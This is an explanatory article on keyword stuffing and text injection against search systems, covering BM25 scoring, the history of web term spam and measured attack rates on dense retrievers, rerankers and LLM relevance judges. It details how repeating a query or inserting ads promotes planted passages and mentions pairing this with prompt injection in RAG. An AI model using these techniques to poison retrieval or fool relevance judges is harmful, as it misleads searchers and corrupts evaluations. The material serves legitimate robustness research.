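# Query-Text and Content Injection: Keyword Stuffing Against Neural Search

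## What text injection is and which search systems it targets

Text injection means adding text to a document to change how a search system ranks or judges it. Site owners did this to older search engines by filling pages with popular search words, which is called term spam or keyword stuffing. Researchers have returned to the subject because many search systems now rank with neural networks, which do not score text by counting words. These systems mostly rank passages, which are a few sentences long, against the query a user typed.

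Suppose a user searches for "symptoms of high blood pressure", and the collection holds two doctored passages. The first is about how large goldfish grow in a roomy tank, and its owner's only change was to add the words "symptoms of high blood pressure" at the start. The second does list the symptoms, but it has the sentence "Drinkers view Finlandia vodka as a prestigious, reputable and great tasting brand." inserted among them. Wikipedia editors once rejected that sentence as promotion. *Exploiting Positional Bias for Query-Agnostic Generative Content in Search* (Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly, 2024) uses it and four others like it as advertisements to plant in passages on unrelated subjects.

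The goldfish passage is an example of query injection, because its owner added the full text of the query. Adding only "symptoms high blood pressure" would have been keyword injection, which uses the query's content words and drops the stopwords, small words such as "of" and "the" that carry little meaning. The vodka sentence is an off-topic injection, which is unrelated text inside a document that is relevant to the query. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) call this last kind sentence injection and test all three. Definitions vary slightly between papers. When Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) inject separate query words in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, they keep the stopwords and put each word at its own random place in the passage.

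An attacker who injects a query wants a page to appear in a search that would never otherwise return it, and the rest of the page can contain whatever the attacker likes. An attacker who injects off-topic text wants to reach the readers a good passage already has. The added text may be an advertisement, a political slogan or abuse. It may also be harmful because of the text around it. For example, when Parry and colleagues had the language model Llama 2 write a vodka advertisement to suit a document on high blood pressure, the result recommended the drink as a way to relax after a day of managing the condition.

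Neither trick requires instructions to a language model, such as a line telling it to call the passage relevant. Using such instructions is prompt injection, a related problem. An attacker can combine the two in one document, using query words to get the page retrieved and instructions to influence what a model does with it afterwards.

### How a search pipeline scores a document

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, describe a three-stage arrangement that is now common. A retriever scores every document in the collection and passes on a short list. A reranker reorders that list with a slower, more careful method. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model then writes an answer from the top few documents. In their set-up, the reranker receives ten documents and the language model receives five.

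An altered document has to pass each of these stages in turn. If the retriever leaves it off the short list, the reranker never scores it. Each stage scores the altered text afresh, so the alteration can decide the outcome at any of them. Words that raise the score under one method may have no effect under another, or may lower it, so the methods need to be considered separately.

The retriever is often BM25, the standard word-matching formula. It scores a document by adding up a contribution from each query word the document contains. It gives more weight to rare words, gives less credit for each further repetition of a word, and corrects for the document's length. Under this formula, the goldfish passage gains from its new opening words, while the vodka sentence only makes its passage longer.

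The alternative is a dual encoder, also called a dense retriever. It is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a list of typically several hundred numbers, and it does this for the query and for each document separately. Training arranges the vectors so that queries lie close to the passages that answer them. Closeness is usually the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{\mathbf{h}_q\cdot\mathbf{h}_d}{\lVert\mathbf{h}_q\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{h}_d\rVert}$$

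Here $\mathbf{h}_q$ is the query vector and $\mathbf{h}_d$ is the document vector. The value is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Because the document vectors don't depend on the query, the system can compute them once in advance and only has to find the nearest ones at search time.

A toy example with two numbers per vector shows how injection can raise a passage's similarity to a query. The first number stands for medicine and the second for fish-keeping, though the numbers in a real encoder don't have such clear meanings. The query is at (1, 0) and the original goldfish passage is at (0, 1), so their similarity is 0. If adding the query to the passage moves it to (0.6, 0.8), the similarity rises to 0.6. The added and original words share one vector, and how far the added words move it depends on what the encoder learned in training. Nobody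 can work that out from the text alone, so measuring it takes experiments. One variant, ColBERT, keeps and compares a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) instead of using one vector for the whole text.

Rerankers are commonly cross-encoders, which take the query and one document together as a single input and output one relevance score for the pair. This lets the network relate each word of the query to each word of the document. MonoT5, a cross-encoder used in several of the experiments, bases its score on how likely it is to produce the word "true" rather than "false" after the pair. Nothing can be computed in advance, since every new query makes new pairs, and *CeQe* (2026) gives this computation as the reason systems rerank only a small set of candidates. *KhyontekAI at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that matches claims on social media to the scientific publications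 behind them. A dual encoder fetches fifty candidates, a cross-encoder scores each one paired with the claim, and the system returns the top five. MonoT5 and similar models score one document at a time, while other rerankers compare two at once or order a whole list in one pass. Yin and colleagues use a language model that orders a whole list.

A relevance judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade a passage's relevance to a query. Alaofi and colleagues give it the query, the passage and a four-point scale, and Tamber reuses their basic prompt. A passage gets a 3 if it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer, and a 2 if it has some answer, though perhaps one that is unclear or hidden among other material. It gets a 1 if it is related to the query but doesn't answer it, and a 0 if it is unrelated. The judge grades each passage separately.

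These judges are often used outside live search. Researchers need large numbers of relevance labels to train and evaluate search systems, and because human labels are expensive, language models now supply many of them. One 2024 track of TREC, a series of retrieval evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, relied on a language model to evaluate the retrieval part of RAG systems. A judge that mistakes the goldfish passage for a medical one would therefore distort these measurements as well as search results. The same kind of model is also an obvious candidate for a defence, since it could recheck passages that a ranker has already let through.

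### What the attacker knows and controls

The attacker in these studies is fairly weak. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker can publish documents that the system will index, but cannot change the query, the other documents, the retriever or the number of results it returns. The attacker also has no access to the model's weights. Text injection therefore differs from attacks that pick words one at a time using the model's gradients, which show how small changes in the input would change the score. Those attacks need far more access, and Tamber notes that they often produce garbled text that is easier to detect.

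In query and keyword injection, the attacker also has to guess what people will type. Most experiments give the attacker the exact wording. This favors the attacker, since a real user may phrase the same need differently, but it is not absurd, because the common searches on a subject are easy to guess. Sung and colleagues relax this assumption by giving the attacker only two or four of the query's words in some runs, and none in others. They also vary how many documents the attacker may plant for each query, from one to five.

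An attacker can inject off-topic text without choosing a query, by editing a document and waiting for searches that already return it. Parry and colleagues take this approach, using a language model to write the advertisement from the document's text alone. In Tamber's version, the attacker adds an unrelated sentence to the passage that the model under test scores highest for a query. The attacker must therefore be able to find that passage, presumably by running the search and copying the top result. In a second version, GPT-4o writes a passage that answers the query and the attacker adds the unrelated sentence to that, so no search is needed.

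### Measures

Top-1 success (R@1) is the share of injected passages that rank first for their query, and top-5 success (R@5) is the share that rank in the top five. Tamber ranks an injected passage against the entire collection when testing a dual encoder, but only against the top 100 BM25 results when testing a reranker, so the percentages for the two kinds of model are not directly comparable. The reranker figures also apply only if the passage reaches the reranker, and in a working pipeline the retriever would have to select it first.

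Rank shift is the number of places a document moves after someone adds text to it. Parry and colleagues replace the original with the altered version among a hundred retrieved passages, rank the set again and take the difference. A positive shift means the document fell, so a drop from fourth place to ninth is a shift of 5. They also report ABNIRML, which measures only the direction of the change. It ranges from −1, when the model always scores the altered version higher, to 1, when it always scores the original higher.

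Sung and colleagues measure target exposure, the share of queries for which at least one document planted for that query reaches the top ten. This is a low threshold, because even with five planted documents, one in tenth place is enough. But it suits RAG, where any document the model receives can influence the answer. To measure the effect on genuine documents, they use nDCG@10, a standard score of ranking quality that rises when the top ten contains more relevant documents or ranks them higher.

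Tamber evaluates relevance judges by counting how many injected passages receive a 3 and how many receive a 2 or a 3. Alaofi and colleagues use the mean absolute error, the average distance between the grade given and the correct one. The correct grade for all their injected passages is 0, so in that experiment the error equals the average grade.

### Test collections

Most of the experiments use MS MARCO, a collection of about 8.8 million passages from web pages that Microsoft's search engine Bing returned for its users' queries. Many neural rankers are also trained on MS MARCO, so these experiments test them on familiar data. The TREC Deep Learning tracks of 2019 and 2020 add queries for which human assessors graded passages from 0 to 3, the same scale the relevance judges later used. Both query sets are small. The 2019 set has only 43 judged queries, so with one injected passage per query,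 each query accounts for more than two percentage points of the result.

BEIR (Benchmarking Information Retrieval) gathers data sets from many fields and tests whether a system copes with material unlike its training data. Tamber lists these sizes for MS MARCO and five sets from BEIR:

| Collection | Material and queries | Passages | Average words per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | web pages; everyday searches | 8,841,823 | 58.1 |
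| Climate-FEVER | Wikipedia; claims about climate change | 5,416,593 | 83.4 |
| TREC-COVID | research papers; questions about COVID-19 | 171,332 | 155.9 |
| FiQA | forum posts; questions about finance | 57,638 | 138.5 |
| SciFact | scientific abstracts; claims written by experts | 5,183 | 211.8 |
| NFCorpus | medical texts; health queries | 3,633 | 232.5 |

Differences in document and query length affect how the experiments should be interpreted. An MS MARCO passage averages three or four sentences, so one added sentence makes up more than a fifth of the resulting text, compared with about a tenth in a SciFact abstract. Sung and colleagues count about eight usable content words in the average SciFact query and between two and three in NFCorpus, so "the full query" can be a whole scientific claim in SciFact but little more than a pair of keywords in NFCorpus.

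### The question in two parts

Whether text injection has fooled a neural search system is clearer for one doctored passage than for the other. The goldfish passage contains no answer, with or without its new opening, so any rise in its rank or grade is a mistake. The passage with the vodka sentence still lists the symptoms. Parry and colleagues appeal to a long-standing principle of retrieval research, that a document should lose rank when it grows longer without becoming more useful, but the principle does not specify how much rank it should lose. The judges' scale gives a 2 to an answer hidden among extraneous material, so a judge that gives this passage a 2 has arguably followed its instructions, though a 3 is harder to defend.

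The evidence therefore has to show, for both neural models and BM25, whether adding query text makes irrelevant documents rank higher and whether relevant documents keep their rank when off-topic text is added.

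## Term spam in older search engines and how BM25 limits it

Site owners have added query words to their pages for almost as long as web search engines have existed, and researchers had studied the practice for years before neural ranking. BM25 dates from that earlier period. Its formula is public, so anyone can calculate how an added query or advertisement changes a BM25 score before running an experiment, then compare the neural results with that calculation.

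### Forms of term spam

*Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) classifies the spam techniques then in use, with help from experts at a major search engine. It distinguishes a page's relevance, or how well its text matches a query, from its importance, or general standing on the web, which engines infer largely from links. Term spam targets relevance. The paper defines spam as any change made to raise a page's ranking without improving the page. Some search engine optimizers, who raise sites' rankings for a living, preferred a narrower definition that covered only words unrelated to the page's subject. The goldfish passage is spam under both definitions, but a page about blood pressure that repeats "blood pressure" forty times is spam only under the broader one.

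The engines of that time scored text with variants of TF-IDF:

$$\text{TFIDF}(p,q)=\sum_{t\in p\cap q}\text{TF}(t)\cdot\text{IDF}(t)$$

The sum runs over the words $t$ that the page $p$ and the query $q$ have in common. TF, the term frequency, is the word's share of all the words on the page. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is higher for words that appear on fewer pages. In Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's example, "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, which gives a TF of 0.2. It occurs in 4 of the collection's 40 pages, which gives an IDF of 10, so it adds 2 to the score. A spammer has full control over TF but little over IDF, which depends on everyone else's pages.

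A spammer can make a page score very high for one query by repeating a few chosen words, or make it match a great many queries by dumping, which means pasting in a large number of unrelated words, sometimes a whole dictionary. Dumping works best on queries with rare words, because so few pages match them that even a poor match can rank near the top.

Two other forms start from existing text. In weaving, the spammer copies a text such as a news article and inserts spam words at random, producing sentences such as "Remember not only airfare to say the right plane tickets thing". The surrounding text hides the repetition from filters that detect the same word many times in a row. In phrase stitching, the spammer joins sentences from several sources, hoping to match queries on any of their subjects.

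The keyword injection that Alaofi and colleagues tested, which scatters query words through a passage, is the same technique as weaving. Query injection is close to repetition, although it adds only one copy of the query, far less than spammers of the time used. Off-topic injection has no exact counterpart among the four forms, because term spammers wanted their own pages to rank and had no use for text that lowered the match. The closest technique in the taxonomy is comment spam, such as a remark about a casino trip posted under an unrelated blog entry, though the spammer's main aim there was to place a link.

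Search engines scored a page's title, body, address and hidden meta tags as separate fields, often with different weights, and spammers put keywords in all of them. For example, they made up site names by stringing together camera models. They also put keywords in anchor text, the clickable words of a link, because engines counted it as a description of the linked page. Spammers abused the keywords meta tag so heavily that by 2005 engines gave it little weight or ignored it.

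A page stuffed with hundreds of words looks absurd to human visitors, so spammers often hid the words. They set the text in the same colour as the background, redirected visitors immediately to another page, or served the search engine's crawler a different version of the page, which is called cloaking. An attacker who adds a single query to a passage has much less need to hide it, because the query can pass for a heading.

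### Links, page fields and spam classifiers

Engines responded by relying less on the words on the page. *Adversarial Web Search* (Castillo and Davison, 2010) describes how spammers adapted to each change. At first they mainly manipulated page text and addresses, often on millions of automatically generated pages. When engines began to rank by links, spammers built networks of pages that linked to one another. Comment sections and wikis later let them place links on other people's pages. Once engines used records of what people clicked, spammers could pose as users.

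The best-known link method is PageRank, which treats a page as important if other important pages link to it. This made it harder for a stuffed page with no links to it to reach the top, however well its words matched. But links could be manipulated too. Castillo and Davison cite a study that ranked 100 million pages by PageRank and found that 11 of the top 20 were there because of manipulated links. Before the 2004 US presidential election, bloggers coordinated their links so that a search for "miserable failure" returned George W. Bush's home page first.

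*The Probabilistic Relevance Framework* (Robertson and Zaragoza, 2009) covers BM25 and BM25F, an extension that takes a document's structure into account in ranking. Separate fields let an engine give a match in the title more weight than the same match in the body. This helps when titles are accurate, but it also means a spammer can gain more by adding a word to the title than to the body.

Another approach used classifiers to detect spam pages before any user typed a query. In *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006) drew 17,168 English pages at random from a crawl by MSN Search, Microsoft's engine at the time, labelled each one by hand, and found 2,364 spam pages. The table compares this figure with those from three earlier samples that Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina compiled.

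| Crawl | Judged by hand | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2002, 429 million pages | 535 pages | 6.9% |
| November 2002 to February 2003, 150 million pages | 751 pages | 8.1% |
| August 2003, 31 million sites | 748 sites | 18% |
| August 2004, 105 million pages | 17,168 English pages | 13.8% |

These shares cover all web spam, including link spam. The researchers behind the 18% figure drew the same number of sites from each of twenty PageRank bands, though the top band held 86 sites and the bottom one 5 million, so the figure does not estimate the share of spam among all sites. The 13.8% is probably too low for the web as a whole, because Microsoft's crawler had already discarded some spam.

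Ntoulas and colleagues then looked for measurable differences in the text. Stuffed pages are repetitive, so they compress more than other pages. Of the pages that compressed to a quarter of their size or less, 70% were spam. Pages with titles of 24 words or more were more likely to be spam than not. So were pages with unusually long words, because some spammers ran words together to catch queries typed without spaces, as in "freemp3". Pages made from random dictionary words contained too few common words such as "the", and their three-word sequences rarely occur in normal English.

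The best single measure, compression, found only 27.9% of the spam. The researchers therefore combined the measures in a decision tree, which classifies a page through a series of threshold tests, and improved it by combining the votes of ten such trees. The final version caught 2,037 of the 2,364 spam pages (86.2%) and wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 legitimate ones.

This was a strong result against bulk spam, which was profitable only at high volume. Castillo and Davison cite a 2005 estimate that a spammer earned a few dollars for each sale through a shop such as Amazon and about six for a sale of Viagra, so making a profit required millions of page views. Most spammers therefore generated their pages automatically, which left statistical traces. Ntoulas and colleagues describe pages with dozens or hundreds of extraneous words. A single six-word query injected at the start of an ordinary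 passage would barely change its compression ratio, vocabulary or word sequences, so these measures offer little protection against it.

### Google's policy on keyword stuffing

Google's current spam policies for web search define keyword stuffing as filling a page with keywords or numbers to try to manipulate search rankings. Examples include lists of phone numbers with no added value, blocks of text naming the cities a page is meant to rank for, and phrases repeated until they sound unnatural. Google enforces the policies with automated systems, including SpamBrain, which it describes as AI-based, and with human reviewers where needed. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

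Google does not set a permitted number of repetitions. Search Engine Roundtable's *Keyword Stuffing Isn't About The Number Of Times A Word Is Repeated* (2023) reports that Danny Sullivan, then Google's public liaison for search, told site owners not to worry about crossing a numerical limit, because what matters is how the words read. Stuffing does not always lead to a penalty. In 2018, Google's John Mueller called it a 1990s technique that search engines had a lot of practice ignoring, and said he thought it should not get a page removed from the index, as Search Engine Roundtable reported. If an engine can ignore the stuffed words, it can still rank the page on the rest of its content.

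Google has since clarified that its spam policies also cover generative AI responses in Search. PPC Land (2026) dates this change to 15 May 2026 and notes that it added no new rules. According to Gizmodo, the definition of spam at the top of the policy page now includes attempts to manipulate these responses, whereas the earlier wording did not mention AI.

A single injected query does not resemble any of Google's examples of keyword stuffing, but it still falls under the general definition of spam, which covers attempts to manipulate ranking by any technique. Off-topic injection is closer to other parts of the policies. One covers hackers who quietly add content to existing pages. Another covers third-party material that a site hosts mainly for the benefit of the site's ranking. Google's example is a medical site with an advertising page about the best casinos. The policies do not show how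 often Google's systems catch a lightly altered page.

### How BM25 scores a passage

The theory behind BM25 goes back to research from the 1970s and 1980s, according to *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, so its limits on repetition and length were not a response to web spam. They correct for ordinary differences between honest documents. The usual form of the formula is:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\dfrac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

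Here $f(t,d)$ is the number of times the query word $t$ occurs in the document $d$, $|d|$ is the document's length in words, and avgdl is the average length in the collection. IDF gives rare words more weight, as before. The fraction scales that weight according to the document, and the constants $k_1$ and $b$ control the scaling. The examples below use the common settings $k_1=1.2$ and $b=0.75$, and an average length of 58 words, as in MS MARCO.

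The constant $k_1$ controls saturation, the decline in how much each repeat of a word adds to the score. In a passage of average length, a word that occurs once has a factor of 1, which rises to 1.375 with two occurrences, 1.57 with three and 1.96 with ten. The factor can never exceed $k_1+1$, which is 2.2. Under plain TF-IDF, ten occurrences in a passage of the same length count ten times as much as one.

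The parameter $b$ controls length normalisation. A longer document has a larger denominator, so the same number of occurrences of a word gives a lower factor. Length has no effect when $b=0$, and the correction is fully proportional to length when $b=1$. BM25 corrects for length because a long document tends to contain more of any word simply by having more words, so each occurrence is weaker evidence of what the document is about.

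BM25 ignores the order and position of words. Castillo and Davison call such methods bag-of-words models. Some engines add a bonus when query words appear close together, and an injected query would receive the full bonus because its words are adjacent.

### The query added to an off-topic passage

Suppose an attacker has a 58-word passage that contains no query words and adds a query of six distinct content words at the start. Without the addition its score is zero. One copy makes the passage 64 words long, and each query word then has the factor:

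$$\frac{1\times 2.2}{1+1.2\left(0.25+0.75\times\frac{64}{58}\right)}\approx 0.96$$

The table continues the calculation for more copies and compares it with the plain TF from Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's formula.

| Copies of the query | Length in words | BM25 factor for each query word | Plain TF of each query word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0.96 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 70 | 1.30 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 76 | 1.47 | 0.039 |
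| 10 | 118 | 1.81 | 0.085 |
| limit | – | 2.01 | 0.167 |

The limit is 2.01 rather than 2.2 because each copy also lengthens the passage. Endless copying raises the BM25 score to only about twice what the first copy gave, compared with more than ten times under plain TF. However, more copies never lower the score, and the first copy alone provides nearly half of the attacker's maximum gain.

How far that first copy raises the passage in the ranking depends on its competitors. If all six words have the same IDF, we can compare passages by adding up the factors, which gives the doctored passage a score of about 5.76. It outranks an honest passage of average length that contains five of the six words once each, which scores 5, and one that contains four of them twice each, which scores 5.5. An honest passage with all six words twice scores 8.25 and stays ahead until the attacker adds a third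 copy, which raises the doctored passage to 8.84.

Many good passages do not contain every word of the query. A passage on the signs of hypertension would help someone who searches for "symptoms of high blood pressure", but BM25 adds nothing to its score for the query words it lacks, even when it uses synonyms. The goldfish passage contains every query word because the query was placed at its start.

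The formula therefore discourages the classic form of term spam but should, in theory, leave query injection largely intact. A spammer who endlessly repeats one of the six words can raise that word's factor only to about 2.17, well below the 5.76 gained by including all six once. Trying to get the last part of the gain also risks detection. Castillo and Davison describe a detector that calculates the highest query-specific score a page could reach with a given number of keywords and occurrences, and treats pages close to that maximum as more likely to be spam. Tamber did not test BM25 as a target for query injection.

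### An off-topic sentence added to a relevant passage

The second case starts from a relevant passage of 58 words that contains each query word twice, so each word has a factor of 1.375. An attacker adds a 20-word sentence that contains none of them. The counts do not change, but the passage is now 78 words long:

$$\frac{2\times 2.2}{2+1.2\left(0.25+0.75\times\frac{78}{58}\right)}\approx 1.25$$

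Every query word's factor falls by the same proportion, so the whole score falls by about 9%, regardless of which words are rare. A second sentence of the same length would lower the factor to 1.15, 16% below its starting value. The attacker can't avoid the loss by moving the sentence, because the formula uses only the total length.

A 9% lower score could move a passage down one place or thirty, depending on how close the other passages' scores are. In Parry and colleagues' experiment, adding unrelated text lowered a passage's BM25 ranking by about 18 places on average, wherever they inserted it.

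The penalty is certain only if the added text contains no query words. An advertisement written to suit the document, like the one that recommended vodka to people managing high blood pressure, may well contain some. In the example, if a query word occurs once in the 20-word sentence, its count rises to three and its factor to 1.46, which is higher than before the attack. If the sentence contains three of the six query words, the passage still scores slightly less than the original, but with four it scores slightly more. An attacker who doesn't know the query could include four by luck if the sentence repeats the document's main terms.

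### Retrieval axioms and neural scorers

BM25's two limits correspond to formal rules called retrieval axioms, which describe how a sensible ranking function should respond to simple changes in a document. Fang and colleagues (2011) set out a number of these axioms, and Parry and colleagues cite two of them. TFC2 requires diminishing returns for repeated query words, and LNC1 requires a penalty for added length that brings no added relevance.

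BM25 follows both rules in the examples above, but neither rule depends on whether the query words form part of an answer. Each repetition of a query word adds less to the score than the one before, but it still adds something, and the first occurrence adds the most. A ranking function can therefore obey TFC2 and still promote the goldfish passage. The axioms give much clearer guidance on the vodka sentence, which is the kind of addition that LNC1 describes.

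Unlike BM25, dual encoders and cross-encoders have no built-in variable for how often a word occurs and no built-in deduction for length, so they can only learn such behaviour in training. A network might learn to discount repetition, or it might raise a passage's score with every copy of the query. It might also give an unrelated sentence more weight at the start of a passage than at the end, which BM25 cannot do.

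The lack of fixed rules could also help a neural model resist keyword stuffing. BM25 has to raise the goldfish passage's score when the query appears in it, because it measures only matching words. A network that has learned to distinguish a list of symptoms from advice on fish tanks could, in principle, leave the passage near the bottom whatever words its owner adds at the top.

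## Experiments that add query words to off-topic passages

Dual encoders usually rank a passage like the goldfish one far down if its owner adds the query only once. When Tamber put one copy of the query at the start of unrelated passages, four of the five dual encoders ranked fewer than 5% of them in the top five. But with three copies, every dual encoder ranked at least 12% of the passages first, ahead of nearly nine million genuine ones.

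These results come from 97 TREC queries, 43 from 2019 and 54 from 2020. The published rates differ in steps of about 0.2 percentage points, which is consistent with five doctored passages per query. Tamber used two kinds of unrelated text. Random passages are MS MARCO passages chosen at random from those with at least one complete sentence. Scrambled passages are strings of words drawn at random from the same collection, typically about as long as an ordinary passage. Neither kind answers the query, except rarely by chance.

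The dual encoders are BGE-base, its larger version BGE-large, Snowflake's Arctic-base and two versions of E5. E5-unsup was trained only on large-scale web data, while E5-sup was trained further for search. The cross-encoders are MiniLM, RankT5-base and two sizes of MonoT5, and they range from 33 million parameters (MiniLM) to 770 million (MonoT5-large). In all the results below, Tamber added the words at the start of the passage, which was usually the most effective place.

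### Repeating the query

The table covers random passages. The first figure in each cell is top-1 success and the second is top-5 success.

| Model | Type | One copy | Two copies | Three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | dual encoder | 0.4% / 1.6% | 9.3% / 28.5% | 17.5% / 42.9% |
| BGE-large | dual encoder | 0.0% / 1.4% | 6.6% / 19.6% | 12.0% / 34.0% |
| E5-sup | dual encoder | 0.0% / 0.0% | 9.9% / 31.3% | 20.4% / 46.8% |
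| E5-unsup | dual encoder | 6.8% / 18.4% | 9.1% / 28.7% | 14.6% / 37.5% |
| Arctic-base | dual encoder | 0.6% / 4.3% | 10.9% / 34.8% | 16.3% / 42.5% |
| MiniLM | cross-encoder | 13.0% / 36.9% | 21.9% / 49.1% | 24.7% / 50.9% |
| MonoT5-base | cross-encoder | 7.6% / 26.6% | 23.1% / 51.8% | 29.3% / 61.2% |
| MonoT5-large | cross-encoder | 4.5% / 25.6% | 20.6% / 48.9% | 27.2% / 57.1% |
| RankT5-base | cross-encoder | 1.9% / 8.5% | 10.9% / 34.6% | 15.7% / 42.5% |

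Each extra copy raised both rates for all nine models. Top-1 success rose from 0.4% to 17.5% for BGE-base and from 4.5% to 27.2% for MonoT5-large. A human reader would notice three copies at once in passages this short. If the query has six words and the passage 58, the copies make up almost a quarter of the resulting text.

In the BM25 example above, the second copy adds only about a third as much to the score as the first. For the neural model BGE-base, the first copy adds almost nothing to the success rate, while the second adds about nine percentage points and the third about eight. These rates can't settle whether neural scores show diminishing returns, because they don't measure how much each copy raises the score. The first copy might lift a passage from millionth place to fiftieth, which doesn't count as a success, and a smaller score gain from the second might then take it to the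 top.

The cross-encoders' rates are not directly comparable with the dual encoders', because the cross-encoders ranked only 100 BM25 results per query. Their rates against the whole collection would be the same or lower, since extra competitors can only push a passage down. In a working pipeline, the rates would also depend on the retriever. BM25 would probably let many of these passages through, because they contain every word of the query. A dual encoder would let fewer through. BGE-base puts only 1.6% of single-copy passages in the top five, although a passage would only need to be in the top hundred to reach a reranker that takes 100 results.

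With one copy, E5-unsup ranked 6.8% of the passages first and E5-sup ranked none. Tamber suggests that E5-unsup may be more sensitive to query words because it had no fine-tuning on search data such as MS MARCO. With three copies, however, E5-sup ranked 20.4% first and E5-unsup 14.6%, so the fine-tuning protected E5-sup only against the mildest version of the attack.

Larger models were not consistently harder to fool. BGE-large was fooled less often than BGE-base on random passages, but the two sizes of MonoT5 had similar rates. On scrambled passages with three copies, MonoT5-large was fooled more often than MonoT5-base, at 39.0% against 32.8%. The retriever BGE-large and the reranker MonoT5-large work in different ways, but they ranked many of the same doctored passages first. A reranker that shares its retriever's weaknesses will correct fewer of the retriever's mistakes.

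### Keywords and scrambled text

Dropping the stopwords usually weakened the attack. With three copies inserted into random passages, keywords alone had a top-1 success rate of 6.6% against BGE-base, compared with 17.5% for the full query. For MonoT5-large, the rates were 13.0% and 27.2%. Dropping the stopwords made little difference for RankT5-base, where the rates were 15.3% and 15.7%.

BM25 would hardly distinguish between these two versions. Words such as "of" appear in so many passages that their IDF is close to zero, and leaving them out makes the passage slightly shorter. Most of the neural models benefited from the full wording in a way that BM25 could not. One possible reason is that "symptoms of high blood pressure" is closer to the natural phrasing the models saw in training than "symptoms high blood pressure" is. Another is that the keywords alone are shorter, so they take up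 a smaller share of the passage. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

Scrambled passages were easier to promote than random ones for every model except MiniLM. With three copies of the query added, BGE-base ranked 43.5% of the scrambled passages first, compared with 17.5% of the random ones. For E5-unsup, even one copy was enough in 20.4% of cases. Tamber finds this hard to explain but suggests that the query words may dominate the model's score when there is no coherent context. The toy example with two-number vectors shows how this could happen in a dual encoder. The original goldfish passage moves the vector towards fish-keeping, while a string of random words has no subject to move it away from the query.

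The random-passage results are still a better guide to a real attack than the random-word results, because an attacker who wants to sell something or spread a claim needs a passage that people can read.

### Differences between collections

The TREC queries were among the hardest to exploit. Tamber repeated the test on five BEIR collections with one copy of the query, using the larger BGE and MonoT5 models. The table shows top-1 success.

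| Queries | BGE-large, random | BGE-large, scrambled | MonoT5-large, random | MonoT5-large, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2019 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 4.2% | 14.0% |
| TREC 2020 | 0.0% | 4.1% | 4.8% | 18.9% |
| TREC-COVID | 1.2% | 34.4% | 14.8% | 26.0% |
| NFCorpus | 3.5% | 34.5% | 50.8% | 62.3% |
| FiQA | 2.8% | 48.1% | 74.6% | 88.6% |
| SciFact | 18.1% | 85.6% | 85.2% | 93.2% |
| Climate-FEVER | 18.1% | 91.7% | 98.9% | 99.9% |

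When a random passage with the query added once was among its candidates, the reranker MonoT5-large ranked that passage first in 4.2% of cases on TREC 2019 and 98.9% on Climate-FEVER.

Tamber suggests that the high rates on Climate-FEVER and SciFact may arise because their queries are claims, such as a statement about the causes of warming. Copying a claim into a passage makes the passage appear to assert it, whereas copying in a question does not add an answer. But MonoT5-large still ranked 74.6% of the doctored passages first on FiQA, whose queries are questions about finance, so the form of the query cannot be the only cause.

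Collection size does not explain the spread either, since BGE-large had the same rate, 18.1%, on SciFact's 5,183 abstracts and Climate-FEVER's 5.4 million passages. Familiarity may partly explain the results for MonoT5-large, which learned to rank on MS MARCO, the collection used with the TREC queries. Its rates were lowest there and much higher on most other material. TREC-COVID fits this explanation less well, because its research papers are unlike MS MARCO, yet the rate was only 14.8%. Whatever the causes, a rate measured on MS MARCO is a poor predictor of how the same model would behave in a search engine for scientific claims or financial advice.

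### Passages that already rank fifth

Adding the query works much more often on passages that already rank near the top. Tamber took the passage that each model ranked fifth for a TREC query and put one copy of the query at the start. BGE-large then ranked it first in 54.6% of cases and MonoT5-large in 71.1%. With random passages, the same change had succeeded in 0.0% and 4.5% of cases. None of the fifth-ranked passages fell out of the top five.

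BM25 scores should change in the same direction. Suppose all six query words have equal weight. The 58-word passage from the earlier example contains five of them once each and scores 5. Adding the query gives it a second occurrence of those five words and a first occurrence of the sixth, which raises its score to about 7.6. The off-topic passage gains more, from 0 to 5.76, but still scores lower than the 58-word passage when both include the added query.

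This test is closer to ordinary search engine optimisation than to the goldfish case. A passage in fifth place is normally about the right subject and may well answer the query. Moving it to first place pushes better passages down, but users still find something relevant. The change would count as spam under Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's broad definition, since the passage is no better than before. However, a site owner who uses a common question as a heading makes much the same change for readers' benefit. The result shows how sensitive the top of the ranking is to the exact words of a query, but not that the models confuse unrelated pages with relevant ones.

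### BM25 under the same attack

Tamber reports no BM25 results for comparison, but the first version of the paper calls it "likely a trivial task" to promote doctored passages under sparse retrieval, the family of word-matching methods that includes BM25. The calculation in the previous section supports that guess. Sung and colleagues provide measurements, using 300 queries from SciFact and 323 from NFCorpus.

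For each query, Sung and colleagues planted five documents in the collection, which was 0.10% of SciFact or 0.14% of NFCorpus. In the main version, every planted document contained the full query followed by text from a benchmark of prompt injections, such as an instruction to translate or encode something. They measured only retrieval, so their results don't depend on whether a language model would have obeyed the instruction. For retrieval, the instruction is just unrelated text next to a copied query. They tested BGE-small, a dual encoder from the same family as the BGE models above.

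| Collection | Retriever | nDCG@10 before | nDCG@10 after | Target exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | BM25 | 0.662 | 0.255 | 100% |
| SciFact | BGE-small | 0.713 | 0.271 | 100% |
| NFCorpus | BM25 | 0.308 | 0.181 | 87.6% |
| NFCorpus | BGE-small | 0.345 | 0.205 | 98.8% |
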